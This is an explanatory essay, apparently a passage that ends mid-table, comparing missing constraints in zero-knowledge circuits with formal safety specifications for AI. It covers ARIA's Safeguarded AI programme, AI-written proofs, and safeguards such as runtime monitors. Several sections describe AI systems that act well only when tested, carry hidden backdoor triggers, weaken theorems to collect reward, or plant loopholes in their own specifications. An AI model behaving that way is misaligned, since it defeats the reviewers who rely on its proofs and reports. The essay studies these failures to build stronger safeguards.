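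Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the possible objection that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI can pose a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

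This last argument is weaker than the others. An AI carrying out one plan has to predict the world along one path and can correct its course on the way, but a guarantee has to cover every path the specification concerns, including those nobody plans to take.

The paper recommends monitoring the system while it runs, since the model may not stay right forever, and switching to a simpler, verified backup if observations contradict the model. A self-driving car can't turn itself off on a motorway, so the backup has to bring it to a safe stop. Operators could also limit how long a guarantee applies and require the system to be verified again before it continues. In the pump example, a monitor would detect a failing motor, but it would not flag the thirteenth hour at full rate, because that doesn't contradict the model.

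### Why tests are not enough for them

Testers may miss a serious fault. Dalrymple and colleagues cite ChatGPT, whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. In the worst case, someone could have given a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. A system could also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

Even a long record of success supports only a limited conclusion. If a car drives a million miles without a failure, it probably fails less than once per million miles, according to the paper. But a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving that far without one. The estimate also assumes that conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

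The paper compares the situation with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but engineers with a better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The paper also describes other expected benefits: regulators and the public could debate a written specification, rival parties could check a proof without trusting each other, and developers could reuse a specification for each new system.

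"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" recommends a portfolio that combines formal guarantees with testing. The record of zero-knowledge proofs supports using both. Years of honest use never exposed the missing constraint in Orchard, while a proof about the deployed constraints would have. But simple tests revealed mistakes in SP1's jump instruction that its theorem had not covered.

### From verified locks to general AI

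Two of the paper's authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had made stronger claims in a 2023 paper whose title calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Dalrymple and colleagues summarise the proposal as starting with simple hardware, such as sensors and memory, each with a proof based on physics that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Engineers would combine these parts into ever larger systems and verify each system on the basis of its components. Where possible, they would replace neural networks with ordinary programs that do the same job and are easier to verify.

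The hardware matters because attackers have broken into verified software by exploiting the physical properties of the chips that run it. In zkVM terms, Tegmark and Omohundro want to remove the chips from the trusted computing base.

Dalrymple and colleagues give near-term examples that are much more modest than their paper's title. These include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. They think such projects don't need complex specifications and would be useful even if the larger ambitions fail. The specifications still have limits. A thief with a stolen password has the right credentials, and a synthesiser that refuses to make any pathogen on a list may still make one that isn't on it.

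Dalrymple and colleagues give eight example applications, which vary widely in how well anyone could specify them. When an AI translates a program between languages, the new program must behave like the old one, and engineers can often express this exactly. The specification for a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and the one for an AI that plans climate interventions is a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem. Someone would still have to turn these goals into precise specifications.

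Another example is replacing old software with verified software, where an AI would infer what the old code was meant to do. The code may be a poor guide to its intended purpose. An AI could have inferred from Orchard's circuit, for instance, that the base point only had to stay the same throughout the loop.

A proof about a lock, a translator or a pump is therefore little evidence that anyone could prove a general AI system safe. The same mathematics may apply, but the specification would have to move from level 3 towards level 6 or 7, and the world model would have to include people.

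### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Dalrymple led it from its start in 2024. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

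In April 2025 ARIA funded nine teams to work on guarantees for such domains, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). By November, Dalrymple had cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that he expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The money went to tools for modelling and verification.

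ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. One reason, according to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, was that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple remains technical adviser, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

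ARIA is backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In these projects, the specification S mostly describes what a program does, and the world model W describes the attacker and the hardware, so the work is closer to circuit verification than to proving a general AI safe.

In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA outlines the kind of specification it wants. One example is software that manages a private network, where only authorised devices may learn about or reach the machines that policy allows them to reach. The theorem would have to hold even after keys change or devices are removed. It would assume that the encrypted connection works and that whoever issues identities has given them to the right people.

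In the same document, ARIA argues very confidently that if engineers can specify a program's possible behaviours and prove that it stays within them, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". That holds only if the specification excludes every harmful behaviour, and ARIA acknowledges a few pages later that the specification, the threat model and the trusted computing base may all be incomplete. ARIA also sets aside deception of users, physical side channels, compromised suppliers and misconfigured systems. Veil Cash and Foom lost control of their money because their systems were misconfigured.

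ARIA planned for an independent red team to attack the systems and find what the proofs leave out. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack and one for review. The red team can watch the work throughout, and the builders must publish their specifications and proofs.

The specification languages are still in development. In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the theory teams listed 22 projects, 15 of them active, meant to produce a single definition of languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. Ammann wants these languages to handle ordinary programs, physical motion, chance and neural networks together. A specification could then limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the system had done nothing.

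Demonstrations outside software are at an earlier stage. A team led by the start-up HASH has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA reports that the team is now building and testing applications with industrial partners. Energy grids and clinical trials remain possible domains, and Ammann's longer list includes controllers for medical devices, such as the hypothetical pump. The research company Galois is developing a benchmark called Metron, also with ARIA funding, to measure how well AI can reason formally about code.

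Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters), she writes that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard", so part of the programme develops tools to help people write and audit specifications, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. For the drug pump, such a tool might simulate a full day at the permitted rate and ask a doctor whether the resulting 120 mg is acceptable.

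## Whether AI can write and check specifications

Formal verification has needed so much skilled labour that few projects could use it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to change that. He isn't worried that a model may invent a false argument, because a proof checker will reject the proof and the model can try again. ARIA hopes that AI will also help people draft specifications and find gaps in them.

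That hope involves three tasks: proving a given statement, finding faults in a statement, and deciding that a statement captures what people want. They differ in how easy the AI's work is to check. A small program can check a proof. A person can usually confirm a fault once the AI produces a case that shows it. But to confirm that a specification leaves nothing out, someone has to compare it with what people want, which they may not have fully written down.

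### Proving a given statement

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof assistant Lean checks its 13 million lines, so readers only need to check the statement of the theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

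Statements about software are harder to judge. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries with fuzzers, and Anthropic turned the tests' expected outcomes into theorems about every input up to a certain size.

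According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of the 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, checked them. The theorems assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. They don't cover other ways of using the libraries.

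Some of the libraries failed at first. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found hundreds of errors that the fuzzers had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, and prepared fixes for them. The finished proofs were about 180 million lines long.

Like determinism in circuits, "the program does not crash" is a property that a tool can check without knowing what the program is for. A decompression library that returned the wrong file would satisfy it, unless a test included an assertion about the file's contents. Claude proved a stronger property of the Linux kernel's zlib code, that it matches the published standard for the format. In both cases, people had already supplied the statement to be checked, either in a test or in a standard.

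Anthropic's theorems are about compiled programs, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a program on x86 processors, which are far more common than RISC-V processors and harder to model. The work combined AI models with guidance from human experts.

### Finding faults

zkSecurity has published two experiments on cryptographic code. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe how the firm examined the zkVM OpenVM. It started with general models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3, and repeated the search when their successors appeared. The models' observations were all valid, and the models rated several of them as critical or high, but none was exploitable.

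Chaliasos and Pham suspect the code was too interconnected. Two modules can each be secure and still be insecure together, so an agent that reads one module should report what it assumes about the others. A report that is too short omits the detail that matters, but if reports are too long, the main agent can't hold them all at once. The firm then ran its own auditing agent, zkao, for more than nine and a half hours. Zkao returned many findings, including a critical flaw now numbered CVE-2026-46669.

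The flaw was in a library for pairings, a calculation on elliptic curves that Groth16's verifier and some digital signatures use. The library's check accepts a scaling factor from the prover. This factor should come from a small part of the field, but the code did not properly enforce that. For a simplified example, suppose the factor must be 1 or 6 modulo 7. Multiplying 2 by it can then give only 2 or 5. If the prover may use any factor from 1 to 6, the result can be any nonzero number, so the check excludes none of them.

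A dishonest prover could therefore make any pairing equation appear true. OpenVM's own proof system was sound, but a program that used the library to check a signature could have accepted a forged one. OpenVM fixed the library in version 1.6.0.

People at zkSecurity still had to confirm that the flaw was exploitable, work out which projects it affected and report it. They could quickly tell that it was worth reporting because zkao had also produced a small working demonstration. They did not have time to study all of zkao's other findings in depth, so the experiment gives no error rate. It also can't show why zkao succeeded where the general models had failed, because zkao both combined information differently and used working methods from the firm's experts.

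*AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes the other experiment, which turned up seven confirmed bugs in CIRCL, an experimental library from the internet company Cloudflare. General models with instructions from zkSecurity's experts found six, and zkao found the seventh. The current version of zkao finds all seven.

| Bug in CIRCL | AI's rating | Cloudflare's rating |
|---|---|---|
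| Rounding errors when splitting a key among several people | Critical | Low |
| A prover can choose the security level of its own proof | High | Low |
| A check of combined signatures doesn't require different messages | Medium | High |
| A proof encodes a number and its negative identically | High | Low |
| A program can skip the check of a shared key | Medium | Medium (already reported) |
| Coefficients don't fit into 64-bit integers | High | Medium |
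| Encryption with access rules doesn't enforce them | Critical | Critical |

The AI gave two bugs the same severity rating as Cloudflare did, rated four higher and rated one lower. One of the four it rated higher was the rounding error. With 100 people, the code may have to compute 100^26, a number with 53 digits, in a format that is exact only to about 16 digits. Some people then receive wrong shares of the key. The AI rated this critical, while Cloudflare rated it low because of its low likelihood. A bug's severity depends on how people use the software, which the code alone doesn't show.

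zkSecurity sells zkao and chose which results to publish. The flaws are real, since OpenVM and Cloudflare fixed them, but the experiments don't show how many flaws the tool misses. Hornby's discovery of the Orchard flaw with Claude, at least, is independent evidence that AI can find serious faults after years of human review.

Most of these bugs broke rules that any cryptographer would recognise. Developers also rely on rules particular to their own software, which they often don't write down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find violations of such rules, and the simplest methods worked best. A model that infers an unwritten rule may infer the wrong one, so a developer has to confirm that the rule exists. AI can also search theorem statements for faults, as Hicks's agent did for SP1.

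### Statements that miss the request

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from FaithformBench, a test by Cornish and colleagues. The researchers gave a model the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 3² · 5 = 45. The model translated the claim into Lean but made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem is vacuous and Lean will accept a proof of the wrong answer.

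All the specially trained translation models in that test silently corrected claims this way, and those best at translating correct statements did it most. A plausible reason is that a model that has learned to produce provable theorems tends to produce one even when the original claim is false.

A specification can also be too weak. *Verus-SpecGym*, from 2026, measures this for Verus, a tool that verifies programs in the language Rust. A good specification has to accept valid examples and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs, which are the same two requirements as completeness and soundness for a circuit. The invalid cases come from the programming contest site Codeforces, where contestants try to break each other's solutions. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), the success rates fell once these cases counted:

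| Model | Valid examples only | With invalid cases |
|---|---|---|
| gpt5.3-codex | 77% | 58% |
| gemini-3.1pro | 82% | 78% |
| opus4.6 | 59% | 51% |

Some AI-written specifications describe a published design instead of the actual code. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude to describe how a database called Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code.

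The opposite danger is a specification that fits the code too well. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) proposes a test that gives a model a requirement and an incorrect program, without mentioning the error, and asks for a specification to check the program against the requirement. If a verifier accepts the program, the specification omits part of the requirement. The proposed remedy is to have the model first work out the expected conditions from the requirement alone. A model may also quietly change the program to fit its specification, and *Spec-Harness* (2026) criticises existing methods for not checking for this.

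These problems also occur outside small test sets. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked proof files from OpenAI (13%) did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed.

### Translating back into English

The obvious remedy is to show another model the request and the specification and ask whether the two match. Amster, Baker and colleagues (*claimcheck*, 2026) tested this on 3,234 such pairs in four formal languages. They and earlier researchers made the wrong pairs by changing correct ones, for example by negating a theorem or weakening a condition. About a third of the pairs contain harmless rewrites, so a model can't score well just by detecting edits.

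Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, depending on the language. The score is the average of the share of correct pairs it accepted and the share of wrong pairs it rejected. In Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, every program with a wrong pair still passed verification.

Amster and colleagues think a model that has just read "sort a list" will read the specification as one for sorting, even if it isn't. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore has one model translate the specification into English without seeing the request, and a second model compare the translation with the request. In one case, the request was to remove the first element of a list, but the translation described a list without its last element, so 1, 2, 3 would become 1, 2 instead of 2, 3. The second model caught the difference.

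This raised the scores to between 87.9% and 93.1%. Part of the gain came from better instructions, which alone raised the simple method's scores to between 83.0% and 88.9%. In Lean, claimcheck scored higher than the simple method with those instructions only because it raised fewer false alarms. It caught fewer of the wrong statements (88.4% instead of 95.9%), and for a safety specification, missing those is worse than raising false alarms.

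Newer models have come out since these studies, so the error rates have probably fallen. But better models would not remove the main limitation, which is that claimcheck compares a specification only with a written request. For the drug pump, it would translate the formula as "never more than 5 mg in any hour" and approve it because it matches the request, even though both omit the doctors' daily limit.

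### Asking people about cases

Kolozyan and colleagues accept that language models may make specifications easier to write and maintain, but hold that the models "cannot establish that [the specifications] faithfully capture protocol intent". If "establish" means "prove", people can't do this either, because a proof can only relate formal statements, and an intention isn't one. StealthDrop's designers knew exactly what they wanted, and they still chose a nullifier that allowed repeated claims.

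AI might help people notice when a specification doesn't match what they want. People often recognise a bad outcome that they would not have thought to forbid. An AI could draft several versions of a specification, search for a case on which they disagree, and ask a person about that case. If one draft for the pump limited the dose per clock hour and another limited it over any 60 minutes, the AI could ask the doctor whether the pump may give one full dose just before two o'clock and another just after. The doctor can answer without reading a formula, and the AI doesn't have to guess.

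The method finds an omission only if some case exposes it. If every draft lacks the daily limit, comparing the drafts won't reveal that it is missing, and somebody has to look at a whole day of treatment. The method also needs people who can judge the cases. StealthDrop's team would have seen immediately why one person shouldn't make two claims, but someone shown a possible future under an AI that manages the climate may not know whether to approve it.

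Another proposal reduces the number of specifications people need to review. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a generator that produces the specification for every task of a certain kind, so people review the generator once. Theorem Labs used this to translate from Rocq to Lean, where "correct" means the same thing each time. The approach is much less promising where each task has its own purpose. An error in the generator would also affect every specification it produces.

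### When the drafter is the system to be trusted

Nobody has to trust the prover in a proof system, because the prover doesn't choose the circuit. When Dusk's verifier accepted selector values from the prover, a prover could switch off the constraints and mint money. An AI that writes the specification for its own behaviour has the same kind of control over the constraints it must meet, and the proof checker offers no protection against that.

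Even an AI with no hidden plan might weaken the statement it has to prove. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent has an incentive to do this if its reward depends on finishing the proof. Dalal saw no sign of this when formalising Succinct's paper with Claude. Even when a mistake in the definitions had made a theorem easier, Claude proved the stronger version the paper claimed. But that was one project, and Claude had instructions never to change a definition without permission.

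Claude did make honest mistakes there. It sometimes reversed the order of "for every" and "there is", which is the difference between "every lock has a key" and "one key opens every lock". A system could also make this kind of error deliberately to create a loophole, and a reviewer would find it hard to tell whether the error was honest.

Asking the same model to review its work helps only partly. In *Verus-SpecGym*, gpt5.3-codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that tests had shown to be wrong, and approved 49 of them. A different model may miss some of the same errors. Blind translation, as in claimcheck, prevents a model from reading the request into the specification, but it would do less against a translator trying to hide a fault, which could usually guess the rough request from the specification.

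An untrusted AI can therefore write proofs freely, but its specifications need a review that doesn't depend on it. Kolozyan and colleagues want projects to record which specifications and proofs a model generated, and who reviewed them. Dalal goes further and recommends that people write the definitions and theorem statements and leave only the proofs to the model. When Claude drafted all three, the project took one to two times as long as writing the paper, instead of the usual ten times.

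That is feasible for a 30-page paper. A specification for an AI that acts in the world could be far too long for people to write or even read without help. They would then have to rely on an AI to help write or read it before they had a guarantee for any AI.

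## Safeguards that work when the specification is wrong

People and AI systems can miss an omission in a specification however carefully they review it. Some protections limit the damage because they don't rely on the main specification. These protections help only if their own assumptions don't fail together with the main system's.

### Counting coins at the boundary

Zcash hides payments within a pool, but the amount of every transfer into or out of a pool is public, so anyone can calculate the pool's balance. *Prohibit Negative Shielded Chain Value Pool Balances* (Bowe and Hopwood, 2019) enforces the turnstile by requiring every computer on the network to reject a block that would make a pool's balance negative. Before that, computers could monitor the balances but did nothing if one fell below zero, so recovery might have required undoing part of the chain.

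If people put 100 coins into Zcash's Orchard pool and an attacker forges another 40 inside it, its notes are worth 140 coins but its public balance stays at 100. The network rejects any withdrawal that would take that balance below zero, so at most 100 coins can leave. A separate rule fixes how many new coins each block creates. According to the Zcash Foundation, the two rules keep money creation fixed even if some shielded pools are vulnerable.

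As the Orchard flaw showed, this protects the total supply but not the people whose coins are in the pool, because an attacker may withdraw forged coins before honest users withdraw theirs. A reader raised this problem on the Zcash forum in response to the disclosure by Wilcox and colleagues. ZODL's *What is the turnstile in Zcash?* is therefore too optimistic in describing genuine coins as free to leave and any counterfeits as stranded, as is Galaxy in calling possible counterfeits "permanently quarantined".

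The turnstile also doesn't detect theft. GitHub Advisory Database's *Missing copy constraint in halo2_gadgets variable-base scalar multiplication allows under-constrained base* (2026) suggests that an attacker might have preferred theft to forgery for this reason. ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* predicts that lost keys will keep Orchard from ever emptying, so the tally may never reveal a forgery either.

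Within these limits, the turnstile depends very little on the circuit. It uses only public amounts and simple arithmetic, so it would hold even if every proof in the pool were false. It could fail if the network's software added the amounts incorrectly, but a missing constraint in Orchard would not cause that error.

Physical systems have similar limits. A fuse cuts off excessive current whatever the cause. A nurse could load only 60 mg into the drug pump each morning, so the patient would get no more than 60 mg a day even though nobody had written the daily limit into the pump's specification. Like the turnstile, this limits the total but not who gets what or when, so the pump could still deliver all 60 mg in an hour if its hourly limit failed.

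Operators can also cap the money, computing time or materials available to an AI system. These caps limit harm that uses up something countable. There is no known equivalent for deception or bad advice, because a harmful message need not use more of anything than a harmless one.

### A second run in sealed hardware

Succinct's *Introducing SP1-2FA* describes an optional second check on SP1's proofs. The customer's program also runs in an enclave, a protected environment on an Amazon server, which signs the output. A contract accepts the result only if both the proof and the enclave's signature are valid and the two outputs match.

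If a contract accepts a proof only when an enclave running the same program returns the same result, a missing constraint is no longer enough for a forgery. For example, RISC Zero's remainder flaw let a prover claim that 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 0. An enclave that ran the program correctly would have returned 2, and the contract would have rejected the proof.

The evidence of what an enclave is running is too large to check on a blockchain. Succinct's *TEE Two-Factor Authentication* explains that a trusted administrator checks it instead and approves the enclave's signing key. A dishonest administrator alone can't get a false result accepted, because the proof must still be valid. To exploit a missing constraint, an attacker still needs the administrator's help or a way to compromise the enclave.

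The two checks are less independent about what the program should do. The enclave runs SP1's own emulator, software that imitates a RISC-V processor. If the emulator and the circuit deviate from the RISC-V standard in the same way, their outputs will match and both will be wrong. LambdaClass' *The future of ZK is in RISC-V zkVMs* attributes an earlier SP1 flaw involving the zero register to SP1's departure from standards. Both checks also run the same application, so they repeat any bug in it, as Succinct acknowledges.

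### Several zkVMs

The Ethereum Foundation (2025) plans for each validator, a computer that votes on new blocks, to check about three proofs. Each proof would come from a different zkVM and cover a different implementation of Ethereum's rules.

The network then has to decide how many proofs a block needs. A high number makes forgery harder, but it also makes it easier for a completeness bug to stop the chain. With three zkVMs, the choices are:

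| Valid proofs required | zkVMs a forger must defeat | zkVM failures that block a valid block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

The protection shown in the table depends on the zkVMs having different flaws. OtterSec found the same type of Fiat–Shamir omission in six systems, although a forger would still have needed a separate false proof for each. Shared components are a more direct problem. Ethereum Foundation's *zkEVM Security Overview* (2026) warns against relying on zkVMs that use the same proof library, and recommends using different compilers too. If a compiler changes the meaning of a program, validators check proofs of "some related but slightly different state transition".

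In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and the system uses the majority answer. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on only about 3 inputs in a million. But if their shared specification is wrong for one input in 10,000, all three will give the wrong answer on 100 inputs in a million, even if every team implements it correctly.

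*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) used 27 versions of one program to test the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. In a million tests, several versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that experiments can't justify the assumption for software that must almost never fail. At a rate of one failure per billion hours, for example, a single system would run for about 114,000 years on average before failing.

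Using different implementations can still protect well against some kinds of error. Regehr suggests on his blog that bugs deep inside two compilers are close to independent, because each compiler represents programs in its own way. He guesses that the errors in Knight and Leveson's experiment were closer to the specification, where programmers tend to make similar mistakes. If that is right, several zkVMs should protect Ethereum better against a forgotten equality constraint than against a mistake about an obscure RISC-V rule.

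### Comparing results

Developers can also use diversity to find bugs before deployment. In differential testing, they run the same program on several systems and investigate any disagreement. Chaliasos and colleagues built zkvmBlast, which compares zkVMs with each other and with Spike, a reference simulator of a RISC-V processor. It has found seven new bugs in SP1, Pico and OpenVM.

One test adds 7 and 3 and writes the result to the register that must always hold zero. A correct processor discards the 10. In SP1 and Pico, one part of the circuit calculated 10 while another required 0, so no honest prover could produce a proof. In another test, a program jumps to an address that isn't a multiple of four. The processor should report an error, but SP1, Pico and OpenVM all carried on. Because the three agreed with each other, the mistake showed up only when they were compared with Spike.

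All seven bugs affected completeness or program execution before proving, and the proof systems rejected the wrong runs, so none would have allowed a forgery. Still, the bugs show that separate teams can overlook the same rule. Conformance tests exposed SP1's jump bug, but they can also miss such rules. The standard riscv-tests suite, for example, covers neither of these two cases.

Spike is a good reference because its developers wrote it separately from the zkVMs. But it follows the same RISC-V standard, so it can't reveal a mistake in the standard or in an application's requirements. Finding those mistakes takes a separately written specification. Two teams told to use "a valid signature" as StealthDrop's nullifier would probably repeat its flaw. If they were told only to allow one claim per person, they might choose different nullifiers, and a test in which one person claims twice could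 expose the difference.

Engineers already use separately developed software. Airbus, for example, has long used different types of flight-control computer in the same aircraft. No general AI system is known to have several independent and complete specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using more than one, but the people writing them may omit the same things if they all start from the same incomplete idea of harm.

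AI makes it easier to produce many versions. The Shape of Code (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this, and cites Knight and Leveson's result as a warning. Ten versions from one model could all contain that model's usual misreadings, so they would not be independent.

### Deploying before relying on it

A new system can run for a while before anything depends on it. *Optional Execution Proofs* (Wedderburn, Drake and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for Ethereum. Computers that opt in would check proofs of new blocks but still run every transaction themselves. A false proof could cause an error in a computer's local record of which blocks are valid, but it couldn't split the chain. A later proposal could remove the repeated execution once developers trust the proofs.

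This is a strong safeguard because the old check stays fully in place. It should also reveal slow provers and valid blocks that nobody can prove. It is much less likely to reveal missing constraints, since honest provers never exploit them. An attacker who knows about a missing constraint would gain little from a false proof while the network still runs every transaction, and so has good reason to wait until the network stops doing so.

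Engineers can test a self-driving car in a similar way, by running its software while a person drives and comparing its decisions with the driver's. AI developers can do this for tasks that people can already do or judge. For other tasks, developers have no equivalent of running the transactions again. A limited release puts fewer people at risk, but it doesn't show whether the results are right.

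### Stopping and repairing

People can stop a system without a correct specification, because they only need to know that something is wrong. Zcash's developers were able to disable Orchard before the corrected circuit went live, but the halt gave no protection during the four years before Hornby found the flaw.

A halt also requires someone with the power to stop the system, and nobody had that power at Aztec Connect or Tornado Cash. Such power is a risk too, as with zkLink Nova's single upgrade account. Designers can reduce the risk by requiring several people to approve a change, or by letting someone pause the system but not alter it.

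Repairs take longer when every project has its own copy of the verifier. *Native proof verification* proposes building proof checks into Ethereum, so that ordinary software updates would bring fixes to every project without each having to decide separately. However, a faulty update could then endanger all of them.

Operators can shut down an AI service, just as factory workers can press an emergency stop button. But stopping isn't always safe, as with the self-driving car on a motorway, and a hospital may be unable to do without the software that manages its drugs. In those cases, something else has to take over.

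### A simple backup for a complex controller

Engineers of safety-critical systems use a safeguard called runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a simple backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. Lui Sha and colleagues developed a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switching mechanism, but not the complex controller, which may be a neural network.

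A robot that moves at up to 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs v² / 2a = 4 / 4 = 1 metre to stop. If the monitor checks the distance to the nearest wall ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check. The monitor must apply the brakes once the wall is less than 1.2 metres away. This keeps the robot from hitting the wall whatever its main software does, provided the sensor and brakes work.

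American F-16 fighter jets have a larger system of this kind. It compares the aircraft's path with a terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, takes control and pulls up. It has saved pilots who lost consciousness. The system needs no description of the mission, so a mistake in the mission plan doesn't stop it from working, but an error in the map could.

A backup that runs the same software as the main system can fail from the same error. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, the main and backup navigation units ran the same software. Both failed because the same number was too large for the space the programmers had reserved for it, and the rocket broke up.

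The monitor also needs its own specification. If the drug pump's monitor checked only the hourly dose, it would repeat the original omission. If the drug slows breathing, as opioids do, the monitor could instead measure the patient's breathing and stop the pump when breathing becomes too slow. That would protect the patient even if nobody had foreseen the cause, such as a missing daily limit, a bag with twice the expected concentration, or a body that clears the drug unusually slowly. It would still miss harm that doesn't affect breathing or that appears too late to reverse.

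Runtime assurance works best when people can measure danger directly and a simple action makes the system safe. For an AI that gives political advice or runs a company, nobody has a reliable way to measure approaching harm, and no known backup is both simple enough to verify and capable enough to take over. Operators can still require approval for some of its actions, but then the people approving them have to recognise the harmful ones.

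## How far the comparison between circuits and AI specifications holds

The record of circuit bugs suggests an argument about AI:

1. Circuits express small, exact relations, and experts write them with money at stake.
2. Circuits still omit conditions, sometimes for years.
3. Safety specifications for AI concern larger and vaguer matters, so they will omit conditions too.
4. A capable AI that searches for the best way to reach a goal will find what its specification omits, as a malicious prover finds a missing constraint.
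5. An AI that provably satisfies its specification may therefore still do harm, and the proof will not show it.

The conclusion is hard to dispute if taken literally, because it is only about what may happen. The drug pump that delivered 120 mg a day, for example, satisfied its specification. The premises matter for judging how often to expect such cases, and in which systems.

### Matching the parts

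| Proof systems | Guaranteed safe AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Safety specification | Most circuits have an exact protocol behind them. A safety specification may have only a wish in ordinary language behind it. |
| Ideal hash function | World model | A hash function is one short program that people wrote. A world model has to describe surroundings that nobody designed. |
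| Proof verifier | Safety verifier | A proof verifier checks a claim about one computation. A safety verifier has to judge a system in every situation the model allows. |
| Malicious prover | Capable AI | A malicious prover wants to cheat. An AI may have no such aim and still end up doing what the specification forgot to forbid. |

The loose comparison in the first row affects the argument most. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Orchard package* (2026) confirms that the Orchard circuit lacked a constraint needed to enforce a condition already in the written Orchard statement. Engineers could therefore compare the circuit with an exact equation. For a household robot, they would have to compare the specification with "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and no software can make that comparison.

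A safety specification is usually the first exact statement of the requirement, so nobody can prove that it is complete. This makes the AI case harder. It also makes the circuit bugs weaker evidence about AI than they first appear, because most of them arose when programmers translated an exact requirement into equations.

### Which bugs support the argument

The first premise is roughly true, but circuits are also hard to write when the developer knows what the circuit should do. Chaliasos and colleagues name mistranslation as a primary cause of circuit flaws, because developers are not used to the programming model and its surprising pitfalls. For example, a programmer may know that a remainder must be smaller than the divisor but forget to add the constraint that enforces this.

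In Lean, an engineer can state fairly directly that the total dose over any 24 hours is at most 60 mg, without encoding the rule as polynomial equations. The faulty theorem statements in verified systems are therefore a better guide to AI specifications than the circuits are. SP1's engineers, Cryspen's developers and the cryptographers behind the LPZK proof all worked in expressive languages and still wrote statements that were empty, wrong or too weak.

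For the second premise, it helps to sort the main cases by gap.

| Gap | Cases | What could have exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Between intention and specification | StealthDrop's repeatable claims; the hashing instructions in the Bulletproofs paper; the setup procedure for Zcash's first proof system; SP1's empty SLTI theorem | Comparing the written requirement with its purpose |
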